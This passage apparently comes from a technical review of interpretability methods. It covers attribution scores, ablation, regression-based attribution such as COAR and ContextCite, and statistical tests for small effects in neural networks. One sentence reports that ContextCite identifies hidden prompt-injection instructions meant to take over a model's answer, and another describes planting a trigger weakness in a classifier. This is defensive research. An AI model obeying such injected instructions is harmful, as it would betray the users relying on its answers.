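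These numbers don't measure how well RelP estimates small effects, because the largest effects dominate a correlation. The test also used the combined output of an MLP at each token, and gradients work better for smaller components such as neurons. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on individual neurons and found that it selected better circuits than integrated gradients in every setting except SAE latents in the residual stream, using one backward pass instead of ten. Selecting a good circuit depends on ranking the right components near the top, so this is also a weak test of whether small scores are accurate.

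Attribution scores can add up correctly and still misrepresent how many causes there are. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits each activation vector into parts, such as one per input token, and carries them forward through the model with the attention weights and neuron activations fixed. The parts always sum exactly to the original activation. The method divides a neuron's activation among the parts in proportion to e^*a*, where *a* is the amount a part adds to the neuron's input. Suppose one part adds 3 and 1,000 others add nothing. The part that drives the neuron then gets only 2% of the credit, and the rest goes to parts that had no influence on it. Hong and colleagues compare this rule with alternatives. Any such rule assumes something about how evenly effects are spread, much as a prior does.

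### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If the two effects have opposite signs, a small relative error in one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If a gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

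To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that produces the indirect effect stops it from cancelling the direct effect. The method takes one extra backward pass per layer and helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

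### Redundancy and self-repair

Saturation and cancellation make an estimate differ from the result of ablation. With redundancy, ablation itself gives a misleading answer.

Suppose an output is 1 if either of two components, A and B, is active, and 0 otherwise. On a prompt where both are active, ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each has a measured effect of zero, but ablating both changes the output to 0. Integrated gradients also give A an effect of zero if they vary only A, because the output stays at 1 along the whole path.

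Either of two changes to the procedure would reveal A and B. The first is to use integrated gradients and vary A and B together, which gives each an effect of 0.5 if the output is the sum of their values, capped at 1. The second is to start from a prompt where both components are inactive and insert the value of one from the original prompt. This reverse form of patching tests whether a component is enough to produce the behaviour, and here either one is. However, if the behaviour needed both A and B, inserting one at a time would have no effect.

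Something similar happens in language models when later components change their behaviour to make up for the loss of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair or the "hydra effect". McGrath and colleagues, whom Kramár and colleagues cite, found that this often makes a component's total effect, which activation patching measures, considerably different from its direct effect.

Kramár and colleagues measured possible examples of later layers offsetting a component's effect. They examined three neurons in Pythia-12B because attribution patching had ranked them much too low. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so later layers must have offset most of what these neurons did. The third had no direct effect. These neurons are extreme cases. Among all components with a direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77, so the typical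 component shows no sign of this offsetting.

A large ratio also doesn't prove that the model has a backup. A later layer might routinely subtract part of what a neuron writes, so removing the neuron would also remove the subtraction. The total effect is small in both cases, but only a backup would replace a function the model needs.

### How these errors change the count

Saturation can make an evenly shared effect look concentrated. Suppose ten components each have a true effect of 0.5, and attribution patching estimates one of them correctly but gives the other nine, which are saturated, a score of 0.015. The top-scoring component accounts for 10% of the summed true effects but 79% of the summed estimates. A cut-off for small effects would remove the other nine. Overestimating the effects of a few components can produce the same pattern.

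Redundancy can hide many causes. Suppose a network has 500 pairs of components, and each pair adds 0.01 to the output as long as one of its members is intact. Ablating the 1,000 components one at a time never changes the output, but ablating all of them lowers it by 5. When components depend on each other, adding up their individual effects overstates the total. If ten components must all be active to produce an output of 1, ablating any one of them lowers the output by 1, so the effects add up to 10.

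The cumulative effect curve divides by the sum of the separate effects, so it is hard to interpret when components are redundant or depend on one another. Researchers can check for these interactions by ablating all the components together and comparing the result with the sum. A large gap shows that the components interact, but a small gap doesn't rule out interactions, because redundancy among some components can offset dependence among others.

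Using more prompts does not correct the errors caused by saturated gradients or redundant components. Shrinkage methods for noisy measurements don't correct them either, because they assume that each measurement is right on average, and these errors recur every time. A component that matters can therefore have a precisely estimated effect of zero. Ablating components in random groups and estimating their effects together by regression can reveal some of the redundancy that single ablations miss.

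The averaging method can also create apparent small effects. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but their fast estimate takes the absolute value for each prompt before averaging. A component that raises the outcome by 0.1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest has a true importance of zero but a score of 0.1. They chose this method to avoid missing components whose estimates happen to cancel. To remove false alarms, they ablate components directly, but only the highest-ranked ones. They tested how well the method ranks components, but not how closely its scores match the true sizes. Counting small effects would require that second test.

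They also offer a test for what the ranking has missed. They ablate random subsets of components and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top of the list. This limit is useful for finding strong causes but less useful for deciding whether an output is dense, since the effects of 10,000 components, each just below a limit of 0.001, could still add up to nearly 10.

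### When ablation changes which latents are active

SAE latents add a further complication, because ablating a latent in one layer can change which latents are active in the next. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies this in TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. In these SAEs, a latent has zero activation when its score (its value before selection) is just below the cut-off, but a tiny rise in the score makes the activation jump to about the cut-off.

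An attribution graph predicts how a change in the earlier SAE's latents affects the scores in the later SAE. It uses the matrix W = EJD, where D contains the directions of the earlier SAE's latents, J gives the rate at which the later layer's activations change with the earlier layer's, and E is the later SAE's encoder. Multiplying a latent's column of W by the change in that latent gives the predicted change in every score.

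The standard graph applies these changes only to latents that were active before the ablation. Li's alternative, the margin graph, applies them to all the scores and then selects the k largest again. (A latent's margin is how far its score must move to change whether it is selected.) Suppose k = 2 and the predicted scores are exact:

| Latent | Score before | Score after | True change in activation | Standard graph | Margin graph |
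|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.85 | −2.00 | −0.15 | −2.00 |
| C | 1.90 | 1.92 | +1.92 | 0 | +1.92 |

Swaps like this one were common. On five public pairs of SAEs, setting one latent to zero changed the next layer's selection of latents in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a latent by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. When setting a latent to zero changed the selection, the latents that entered or left accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

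Li divided the error of each prediction by the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. For a pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 latents of which 16 are active at a time, the median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. Most of the improvement came from selecting the active latents again. A control that predicted all the scores but applied the old cut-off had an error of 0.516 over a mix of strong and mild interventions, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

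The margin graph is limited because it still relies on a straight-line approximation between the two layers. When Li ablated all 16 active latents at once on the same pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly higher than the standard graph's 0.631. The margin graph was also slower than running the layer again for each ablation. On a data-centre graphics processor, it took 10.3 milliseconds for 48 ablations, while rerunning the layer took 2.9. Li recommends running the layer again if a researcher needs only the changed activations.

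Li then tested whether better predictions of the latents also give better predictions of the model's output. The test used a subject-verb agreement task and the same pair of SAEs. For each ablation, Li wrote the predicted activations of the later SAE into the model, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the change the ablation actually caused. Over 4,893 ablations, the average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237, so the margin graph predicted the output less accurately than this baseline, even though it was better than the standard graph at predicting latents.

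The SAE's reconstruction error explains this. In the example above, suppose that B and C have perpendicular directions and that their scores measure the model's activation along those directions. The model's activation then moves by −0.15 along B and +0.02 along C, a distance of about 0.15. The SAE's reconstruction moves by −2.00 and +1.92, a distance of about 2.8. Since the activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, the error must change by +1.85 along B and −1.90 along C. Li's test kept the error at its old value, so the margin graph's correct predictions about the latents produced a change in the activation far larger than the real one. The standard graph predicted a move of −0.15 along B and none along C, which is wrong about the latents but almost right about the activation.

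The mismatch was less extreme in the real SAEs. On the public TopK pairs, the latents that entered or left typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total change in the model's activation, and the change in the error cancelled the excess.

Counting the latents that respond to an ablation can therefore mislead about how widely its effects spread. Many of the large responses come from the TopK rule and mostly disappear once the error is included. Li found much smaller jumps in two SAEs that used a ReLU, where activations rise gradually from zero. An ablation still moved some latent across zero in 69% of cases, but those latents accounted for only 5% of the squared change, compared with 80% for TopK SAEs on the same model and layers. The two sets of SAEs were also trained differently, so the TopK rule may not explain the whole difference.

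The output test covers one task and one pair of SAEs on a very small model, and it depends on holding the error fixed. Li leaves open whether better predictions of latents would help researchers find more faithful circuits.

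## Estimating all effects together by regression

Researchers can detect redundancy that single ablations miss by ablating many random groups of components and using regression to estimate how much each component contributes. This takes fewer ablations when the effects are sparse than when they are dense, so a researcher who can run only a few has to assume sparsity in advance.

### The procedure

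Let v be a list with one entry per component: 1 if the researcher keeps the component and 0 if she ablates it. Let f(v) be the model's output with those ablations. The procedure has two steps:

1. Draw m random lists, run the model with each one, and record f(v).
2. Find the constant b and the coefficients w₁ to w_N that bring b + w₁v₁ + … + w_N v_N as close as possible to the recorded outputs.

The coefficient wᵢ is the attribution score of component i. Suppose that three components A, B and C really contribute 3, 1 and 0, and that four runs give these outputs:

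| Components kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B | 4 |
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, C | 1 |
| C | 0 |

The simplest estimate of A's effect is the average output with A minus the average without it, which is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. This is too high because B was present in both runs with A but in only one of the runs without it. Least squares fits all the coefficients together, which separates A's effect from B's. The second and third runs differ only in A, so the difference between their outputs, 3, is A's coefficient. Comparing the other runs gives 1 for B and 0 for C.

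### Why dense effects need more ablations

Suppose the output really is a sum of separate effects, and each run keeps each component with probability 1/2. When we estimate the effect of one component by a difference of means, all the others act as noise. Component j adds wⱼ to a random half of the runs, so it contributes wⱼ²/4 to the variance of the output. Each of the two averages covers about m/2 runs, so the variance of their difference is about

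2 × (Σw²/4) / (m/2) = Σw²/m.

If k components have equal effects of size w and the rest have none, the variance is about kw²/m, so the standard error is about w√(k/m). The ratio of an effect to its standard error is about √(m/k), which doesn't depend on w because larger effects also create more noise. A ratio of 2 takes m ≈ 4k ablations, which is 20 ablations for 5 effects and 4,000 for 1,000 effects.

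A ratio of 2 is too low to pick out 5 components from 5,000, because about 230 of the irrelevant ones would reach it by chance. A cut-off of √(2 ln 5,000), or about 4.1 standard errors, would avoid most of these false alarms. Reaching a ratio of 4.1 takes about 85 ablations when there are 5 effects and about 17,000 when there are 1,000.

Least squares removes the noise from other components by estimating their effects too. With N components and a constant, there are N + 1 unknowns. If the response is linear and noise-free, N + 1 linearly independent ablations determine them exactly, whether the effects are sparse or dense.

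The lasso can estimate the coefficients from fewer ablations than there are coefficients, but only if most of them are zero. For noise-free data, a standard estimate of the number of ablations required is 2k ln(N/k) + 1.25k, where N is the number of coefficients and k is the number that are nonzero.

| Equal effects among 5,000 components | Difference of means, ratio of 2 | Least squares, exact | Lasso, exact |
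|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5,001 | About 75 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,001 | About 4,500 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 5,001 | No saving |

A lasso fit generally has no more nonzero coefficients than there are ablations, so 75 ablations would yield at most 75 causes even if all 5,000 components mattered. A short list of causes is evidence of sparsity only if the fitted model also predicts the results of new ablations.

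Ablating the 5,000 components one at a time would also give exact answers in this idealised case, with about as many runs as least squares needs. Random subsets have an advantage if the outputs are noisy, for example because each run uses a different sample of prompts. Suppose the noise in each output has variance σ², and there are 1,000 components and 2,000 runs. Ablating each component alone twice gives each estimate a variance of about σ²/2. Ablating random halves and fitting by least squares reduces this to about 4σ²/(2,000 − 1,000), or 0.004σ², because every run carries information about every component. This reduction is most useful when effects are small and numerous.

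### Model components

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) applied the procedure to parts of trained networks and called their method COAR, for "component attribution via regression". They ablated a component by setting its weights to zero, and measured the output as the logit of the image's correct class minus the highest other logit. They fitted a separate regression for each test image, using least squares without a sparsity penalty.

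| Model | Components | Share ablated in each run | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, photographs (ImageNet) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, photographs (ImageNet) | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

To test the scores, Shah and colleagues ablated new random subsets and compared the actual outputs with the predicted ones. When they removed 5% of the filters in the ResNet-50, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs. The best of the four other methods they tested, which added up the effects of ablating each filter alone, reached only 0.34. A filter's effect when removed alone is evidently a poor predictor of its effect when a thousand others are also missing. The test favours COAR, though, because its scores were fitted to subsets of the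 same kind.

Ablating a smaller share of the components at a time keeps the network closer to normal, but each component is ablated less often. Removing half of a network's filters at once would probably leave little of its behaviour to explain. In a linear, noise-free network, the variance of the difference of means is Σw²/m for any share. But if the part of the output that the linear model can't explain acts as noise, ablating 5% at a time takes about five times as many runs as ablating half to reach the same precision.

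A rough calculation indicates how well COAR could measure dense effects. Suppose that the linear part of the response accounts for a share L of the output's variance, and that all N effects are equally large. The squared ratio of each coefficient to its standard error is then about

L/(1 − L) × (m − N)/N.

If we allow for estimation error, the correlation of 0.65 suggests that L is about one half. For the ResNet-50, each coefficient would then be only about twice its standard error, even after 100,000 ablations. If the same variance came from 100 filters, each of their coefficients would be about 30 times its standard error. COAR can therefore identify strong filters reliably, but it would measure a dense set of effects only roughly.

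Least squares almost never gives a coefficient of exactly zero, so counting nonzero coefficients would make every prediction look dense. But Shah and colleagues found that ablating a small set of components can change a network's behaviour. They used the scores to choose eight of the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, and ablating these cut its accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. In another network, they planted a weakness by adding a blue square to half of the training images of aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%, and ablating 25 components raised it to 84%.

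An image classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so removing a few of the strongest contributions can change its answer even if thousands of others remain. These edits therefore don't show that only 8 or 25 components cause the behaviour.

### Passages in a prompt

The same regression can attribute a language model's answer to parts of the text it was given. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of sentences from a prompt, keeping each sentence with a 50% chance, and measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer. It converts this probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which suits a linear model better because it has no upper or lower limit, and fits the coefficients with the lasso.

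In ContextCite's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. The method used only 32 ablations, too few for ordinary least squares to determine 98 coefficients. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The outputs fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

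Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify the lasso with two pieces of evidence from a news summarisation task and a question-answering task. They first counted the sentences whose removal changes the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. The number was small even for long texts, so few sentences have large effects individually. But this count would miss many small effects that add up. If each of 90 sentences changed the log-probability by 0.1, none would be counted, yet together they would change the probability by a factor of about 8,000. Two sentences that state the same fact could also both go uncounted, because removing one leaves the other in place.

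The second piece of evidence is that, with few ablations, the lasso predicted the effects of new random ablations more accurately than least squares did. The new ablations removed many sentences at once, so if small contributions had added up to a large effect, the lasso's errors would have been larger. However, least squares performs badly with so few data whether effects are sparse or dense, because it has no penalty to control noise. Ridge regression would be a better comparison, since it can also work with few ablations but assumes that effects are dense.

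In tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or outperformed methods based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. The tests measured how far the answer's probability fell without the top one, three or five sentences, and how well the scores ranked the effects of random ablations. Using up to 256 ablations could improve the results. A separate test used text with hidden instructions meant to take over the model's answer, an attack that is sparse by design when it succeeds. ContextCite ranked the hidden instructions first more than 95% of the time.

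*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) also assumes that few passages matter. It estimates the effects of removing single passages, which normally takes one run per passage. To save runs, it first removes whole paragraphs, then examines only the sentences in the most important ones. On a question-answering dataset, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects. This suggests that interactions within paragraphs are usually modest, although a few large effects alone could produce such a correlation.

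Searching by paragraph works well if most paragraphs can be ignored. If every paragraph had a small effect, discarding the lowest-ranked ones would lose much of the total effect. Liu and colleagues evaluate their shortcuts by how well they recover passages with unusually high scores, so the results don't show how accurately the method estimates small scores.

The sparsity these studies report may depend on their tasks. The answer to a factual question is often in one or two sentences, and a sentence in a summary usually condenses a small part of an article. A judgement about the tone of a long report could depend slightly on nearly every sentence.

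ContextCite needs new ablations for every answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduce AT2, which avoids this without assuming that few passages matter. It learns one coefficient per attention head from ablations on many training examples. To score a passage in a new prompt, AT2 multiplies the attention the passage receives from each head by that head's coefficient and adds up the results. They report that it performs about as well as methods that ablate every example. AT2 assumes that attention weights indicate how much each passage matters, and that the same heads are informative for different prompts.

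### Training examples

COAR and ContextCite build on earlier work that traced predictions back to training data. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues approximate the result of training with a linear model that has one coefficient per training example. For each ablation, they leave out a random part of the dataset, train a new model on the rest, and record its output on the test example of interest.

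Collecting enough samples takes much more compute in this setting, because every data point requires a full training run. If 1,000 training images had equal effects on a prediction, a difference of means would need about 4,000 trained models to reach a ratio of 2. The real number would be higher, because random starting weights make even models trained on the same images differ. This variation is noise in the ordinary sense, which a fixed network given a fixed input doesn't have.

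If only a few training examples matter, a sparsity penalty can reduce the number of models required. But the penalty also tends to shorten the list of influential examples, so a short list is weak evidence that influence is concentrated. A better test is to remove the listed examples, retrain, and measure how much of the predicted change occurs.

### When components interact

A linear model assumes that a component adds the same amount whichever others are present. The simplest exceptions involve two components, A and B, and an output that is either 0 or 1. The table compares two measures of A's effect in these cases. The first is the output with both components present minus the output with only A ablated. The second is A's regression coefficient when each component is kept in half of the runs. The values for B are the same.

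| Output is 1 if | Effect of A with B present | Regression coefficient of A | Variance explained by the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are present | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| At least one is present | 0 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Exactly one is present | −1 | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, regression detects a redundant pair that single ablations miss. But the coefficients are the same in the first row, so they can't distinguish components that can replace each other from components that only work together. In the third row, the output depends entirely on A and B, but both coefficients are zero because each component raises the output as often as it lowers it.

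The coefficients also depend on the share of components ablated. In the earlier example, 500 redundant pairs each add 0.01 to an output as long as at least one member is intact. If researchers ablate half of the components in each run, a component matters only when its partner is also ablated, which happens half of the time. Its coefficient is therefore 0.005, and the 1,000 coefficients add up to the correct total of 5. Least squares would need about 3,000 ablations for each coefficient to be twice its standard error. If researchers ablate only 5% of the components at a time, the partner is ablated in 5% of runs. The coefficients then fall to 0.0005 and add up to 0.5, which misses 90% of the total effect.

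The difference is greater for larger groups. If an output requires all of ten components, each has a coefficient of 0.002 when half are ablated and 0.63 when 5% are. COAR's scores also depend on the share ablated, but less strongly. On the ResNet-18, scores fitted with 10% of filters ablated predicted new outputs with a correlation of 0.74 at the same share, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. Shah and colleagues think the decline may mean that a linear model is too simple, and suggest trying decision trees or kernel methods.

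Another solution is to add interactions to the regression:

f(v) = b + Σwᵢvᵢ + Σwᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ + Σwᵢⱼₖvᵢvⱼvₖ + …

The coefficient wᵢⱼ measures what i and j contribute together beyond their separate effects. With enough terms, this formula can represent any response exactly, but the number of terms grows very quickly. A text of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples, and the ResNet-50 has about 258 million pairs of filters. Estimating them all by least squares is impractical, so researchers have to assume that most interactions are zero. If only ten of the 4,851 single and pairwise terms for the 98 sentences were nonzero, then by the estimate above the lasso could find them with about 140 ablations, provided the terms are coded to be uncorrelated.

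*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) takes this approach. According to *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta et al., 2026), the method provably recovers the interaction coefficients if they are few and randomly placed. The second condition may not hold for text, where sentences about the same fact are more likely to interact than unrelated ones.

Even the number of interactions depends on how we write the formula. An output that requires all ten components has a single nonzero term, v₁v₂…v₁₀, while an output that requires at least one of the ten has 1,023. If we instead record which components are missing, the "at least one" output needs only a constant and one interaction, and the "all ten" output needs 1,024 terms. A method that assumes few interactions therefore also assumes a particular way of coding the components, much as counts of features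 depend on the basis.

### A method with an error guarantee

Regression on random subsets estimates average effects over many incomplete prompts. Liaw and colleagues instead estimate the effect of removing each token from the full prompt, without a separate run for every token. They also prove a bound on the error, and earlier methods for attributing answers to context lack such a bound.

Their method removes tokens gradually instead of deleting them outright. Each token has a weight between 0 and 1 that reduces other tokens' attention to it, where 0 leaves the token in place and 1 removes it. The output is then a smooth function of the weights, and a Taylor series can describe it near the full prompt. The first-order coefficients are the gradient, which attribution patching also uses. The higher-order terms correct for curvature, but n tokens have n² second-order coefficients and n³ third-order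 coefficients.

Random directions make it possible to estimate the required coefficients without computing all of them. Suppose the second-order part for two tokens is

a₁₁w₁² + 2a₁₂w₁w₂ + a₂₂w₂².

Removing only the first token means setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0, so the required coefficient is a₁₁. Half of the slope with respect to w₁ is a₁₁w₁ + a₁₂w₂. Now set each weight to +1 or −1 at random and multiply this quantity by w₁. The result is a₁₁ + a₁₂ if the signs agree and a₁₁ − a₁₂ if they differ, which averages to a₁₁. One backward pass provides such an estimate for every token at once. (The actual method uses random complex numbers, because it also has to estimate terms above second order.)

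With m random directions, the variance of the estimate for token i in this simplified version is the sum of aᵢⱼ² over all other tokens j, divided by m. This has the same form as the variance of a difference of means, but the noise comes from interactions with other tokens rather than from their separate effects.

The guarantee depends on stability, the assumption that the coefficients shrink quickly as the order rises. For order r, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients must be at most α(B)/B^r for every positive B. The proof uses B = 4, which limits this square root to α(4)/16 for second-order coefficients and α(4)/64 for third-order ones. Stability doesn't require effects to be sparse. For example, when α(4) is 1, ten thousand tokens could each have a first-order effect of 0.0025, for a total of 25.

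Under this assumption, the method estimates all the removal effects to within ε × α(4), with a fixed probability of success. The number of calls to the model grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Some of these calls remove one token at a time, to measure exactly the effects of the tokens whose estimates seem noisiest. An earlier technique would need a number of calls roughly proportional to log(n)/ε². Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor.

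The guarantee may offer little practical benefit at present. With the constants in the proof, an ε of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure would take more than 100,000 calls, and for a prompt with fewer tokens than that, the algorithm removes every token in turn. Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, so the method might work with far fewer calls. But each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it computes higher derivatives, and the guarantee limits each error separately, not their total.

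The only experiment used a prompt with 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. Liaw and colleagues removed that passage exactly and used eight random directions to estimate the effects of the other 11 in Llama-3.2-1B. Across 128 trials, the estimates varied less than the earlier technique's did with the same number of directions. The size of the coefficients fell from the first order to the fourth, as expected under stability, but the researchers always kept the passage with the answer in place for this measurement. They describe the experiments as "extremely minimal" and acknowledge that removing the 12 passages one by one might be faster.

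## Testing whether a small effect is real

These methods give every component a score, and few scores are exactly zero. To decide which scores reflect real effects, researchers often test each component separately. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of getting a score at least this far from zero if the true effect is zero. By convention, an effect is called significant if p is below 0.05. With normally distributed noise, this means a score more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

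### False discoveries among thousands of tests

Suppose 100 of 10,000 components have real effects, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). The tests detect 80 of the 100. They also flag 5% of the 9,900 components that have no effect, which is 495, so 86% of the 575 findings are false.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 by the number of tests, so p must be below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder correction in 1995, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. For a limit of 5% and N tests, it works as follows:

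1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/N.
3. Report the k components with the smallest p-values.

With ten tests, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and so on up to 0.05. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05, the procedure reports three components.

Both corrections miss many real effects. A true effect that the usual cut-off detects 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is below both corrected cut-offs in this example, which are about 4.0 standard errors for Benjamini–Hochberg and 4.6 for Bonferroni.

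| Rule | Real effects found, of 100 | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | About 11 | About 0.6 | 5% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | About 4 | About 0.05 | 1% |

More data can recover most of the missed effects. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves each standard error, and Benjamini–Hochberg then detects about 98 of the 100 real effects, with about five false findings. But the required number of prompts rises with the inverse square of the effect's size, so an effect ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many prompts.

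The correction is least useful when effects are dense. In the dense world described earlier, all 1,000 effects are real and equal to half a standard error. Benjamini–Hochberg would usually detect none of them, although their sum is 16 of its own standard errors from zero.

### How selection exaggerates effects

Weak effects that pass a significance test look much larger than they are. Suppose a true effect is 0.5 and its standard error is 1. An estimate is significant only if its size exceeds 1.96, which is 3.9 times the true effect. About 8% of experiments produce such an estimate. These significant estimates have an average size of 2.4, almost five times the true effect, and about 9% of them have the wrong sign. A stricter cut-off increases the exaggeration. At 4 standard errors, a significant estimate must be at least eight times the true effect.

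Selecting only the significant estimates can also make dense effects look sparse. About 79 of the 1,000 components in the dense world would pass the uncorrected test. Their estimates would add up to about 158, or 32% of the true total of 500, while their true effects add up to only 40, or 8%. A researcher who compared the significant estimates with the total would conclude that 8% of the components account for about a third of the total effect.

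Measuring the selected components again on new prompts removes this bias, because the new noise is unrelated to the selection. Empirical Bayes shrinkage reduces it without new data if the fitted prior is about right. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) takes the first approach, choosing SAE latents in two small Pythia models on one part of the text and testing them on another. Splitting the data is harder for rare latents. The twelve latents that first looked most selective responded mainly to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, which was too few for an intervention.

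### Effects that are too small to matter

A statistically significant effect may still be negligible. Changing almost any part of a network changes its output slightly, so with enough prompts nearly every component would have an effect significantly different from zero. A researcher who counted every significant component as a cause would find more causes by running more prompts.

A better approach is to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. The range of these effects is called the region of practical equivalence. If the region runs from −0.1 to 0.1 logits, an effect matters if its whole confidence interval is outside the region and is negligible if the whole interval is inside. Otherwise, the data are insufficient to decide.

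| 95% interval for the effect | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.35 | Yes | Large enough to matter |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | Yes | Negligible |
| −0.03 to 0.05 | No | Negligible |
| −0.15 to 0.25 | No | Insufficient data |

Claims that an ablation leaves something unchanged also need such a region. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) tests whether certain SAE latents detect ungrammatical sentences. If they do, ablating them should affect the model's preferences on ungrammatical sentences but not on grammatical ones. The test allows a small change on grammatical sentences, because any ablation introduces some noise.

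*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tests whether an effect exceeds a chosen threshold rather than zero. In activation patching, a researcher copies a component's value from a normal run into a corrupted one, and the score is the share of the behaviour that returns. The researcher certifies the component if the lower confidence limit for its average score exceeds the threshold.

This score is unsuitable for counting weak effects because it replaces negative values with zero. Like an average of absolute values, it can be positive even when a component's effects cancel across prompts.

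### Checking results while an experiment runs

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. If she tests after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 19%.

Anytime-valid tests let a researcher check the results as often as she likes. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) defines the main tool, an e-process, as a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

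An e-process works like a bet against the null hypothesis. For example, the null might be that ablating a latent is equally likely to raise or lower the outcome on each prompt. The researcher starts with a total of 1, then multiplies it by 1.2 each time the outcome falls and by 0.8 each time it rises. If the null is true, the average multiplier is 1, so the total is not expected to grow. If the ablation lowers the outcome on the first 17 prompts, the total reaches 22 and the researcher can stop testing.

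This flexibility requires wider intervals. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a simple 95% interval for a fixed sample. After 738 tests, its half-width is 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the simplest anytime-valid version. A more efficient version based on betting adapts to how much the scores vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applies these ideas to SAE latents, building one e-process per latent from pairs of runs with and without ablation. It then uses e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-processes, which limits the false discovery rate even when the tests depend on each other. The original Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires tests that are independent or positively dependent in certain ways, and tests of latents on the same prompts may not meet either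 condition.

Khera tested 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 small on sentences that the model must complete with the right name. With 89 candidates and a limit of 5%, e-BH reports a single latent only if its e-process reaches 1,780, but it can report six if each reaches about 297. It reported six, five of which have published interpretations that fit the task.

Khera also tried Model-X knockoffs and found none on the same data. In this method, which Enkhbayar (2025) describes in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, the researcher creates an artificial copy of each latent. The copy is related to the other latents in the same way as the original but carries no extra information about the outcome. The researcher then keeps the latents that predict the outcome much better than their copies do.

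The other 83 latents may still have effects. On an artificial task with known answers, Khera's procedure produced no false findings in ten runs, but it found features in proportion to the size of their effects, so it tended to miss the weak ones.

### Networks in which there should be nothing to find

Limiting chance findings isn't enough if the analysis also produces findings in a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without correcting for multiple tests, they found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with the sentiment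 of 300 film reviews. Several correlations are significant at the 5% level without a correction, but according to the paper, they would probably not survive one.

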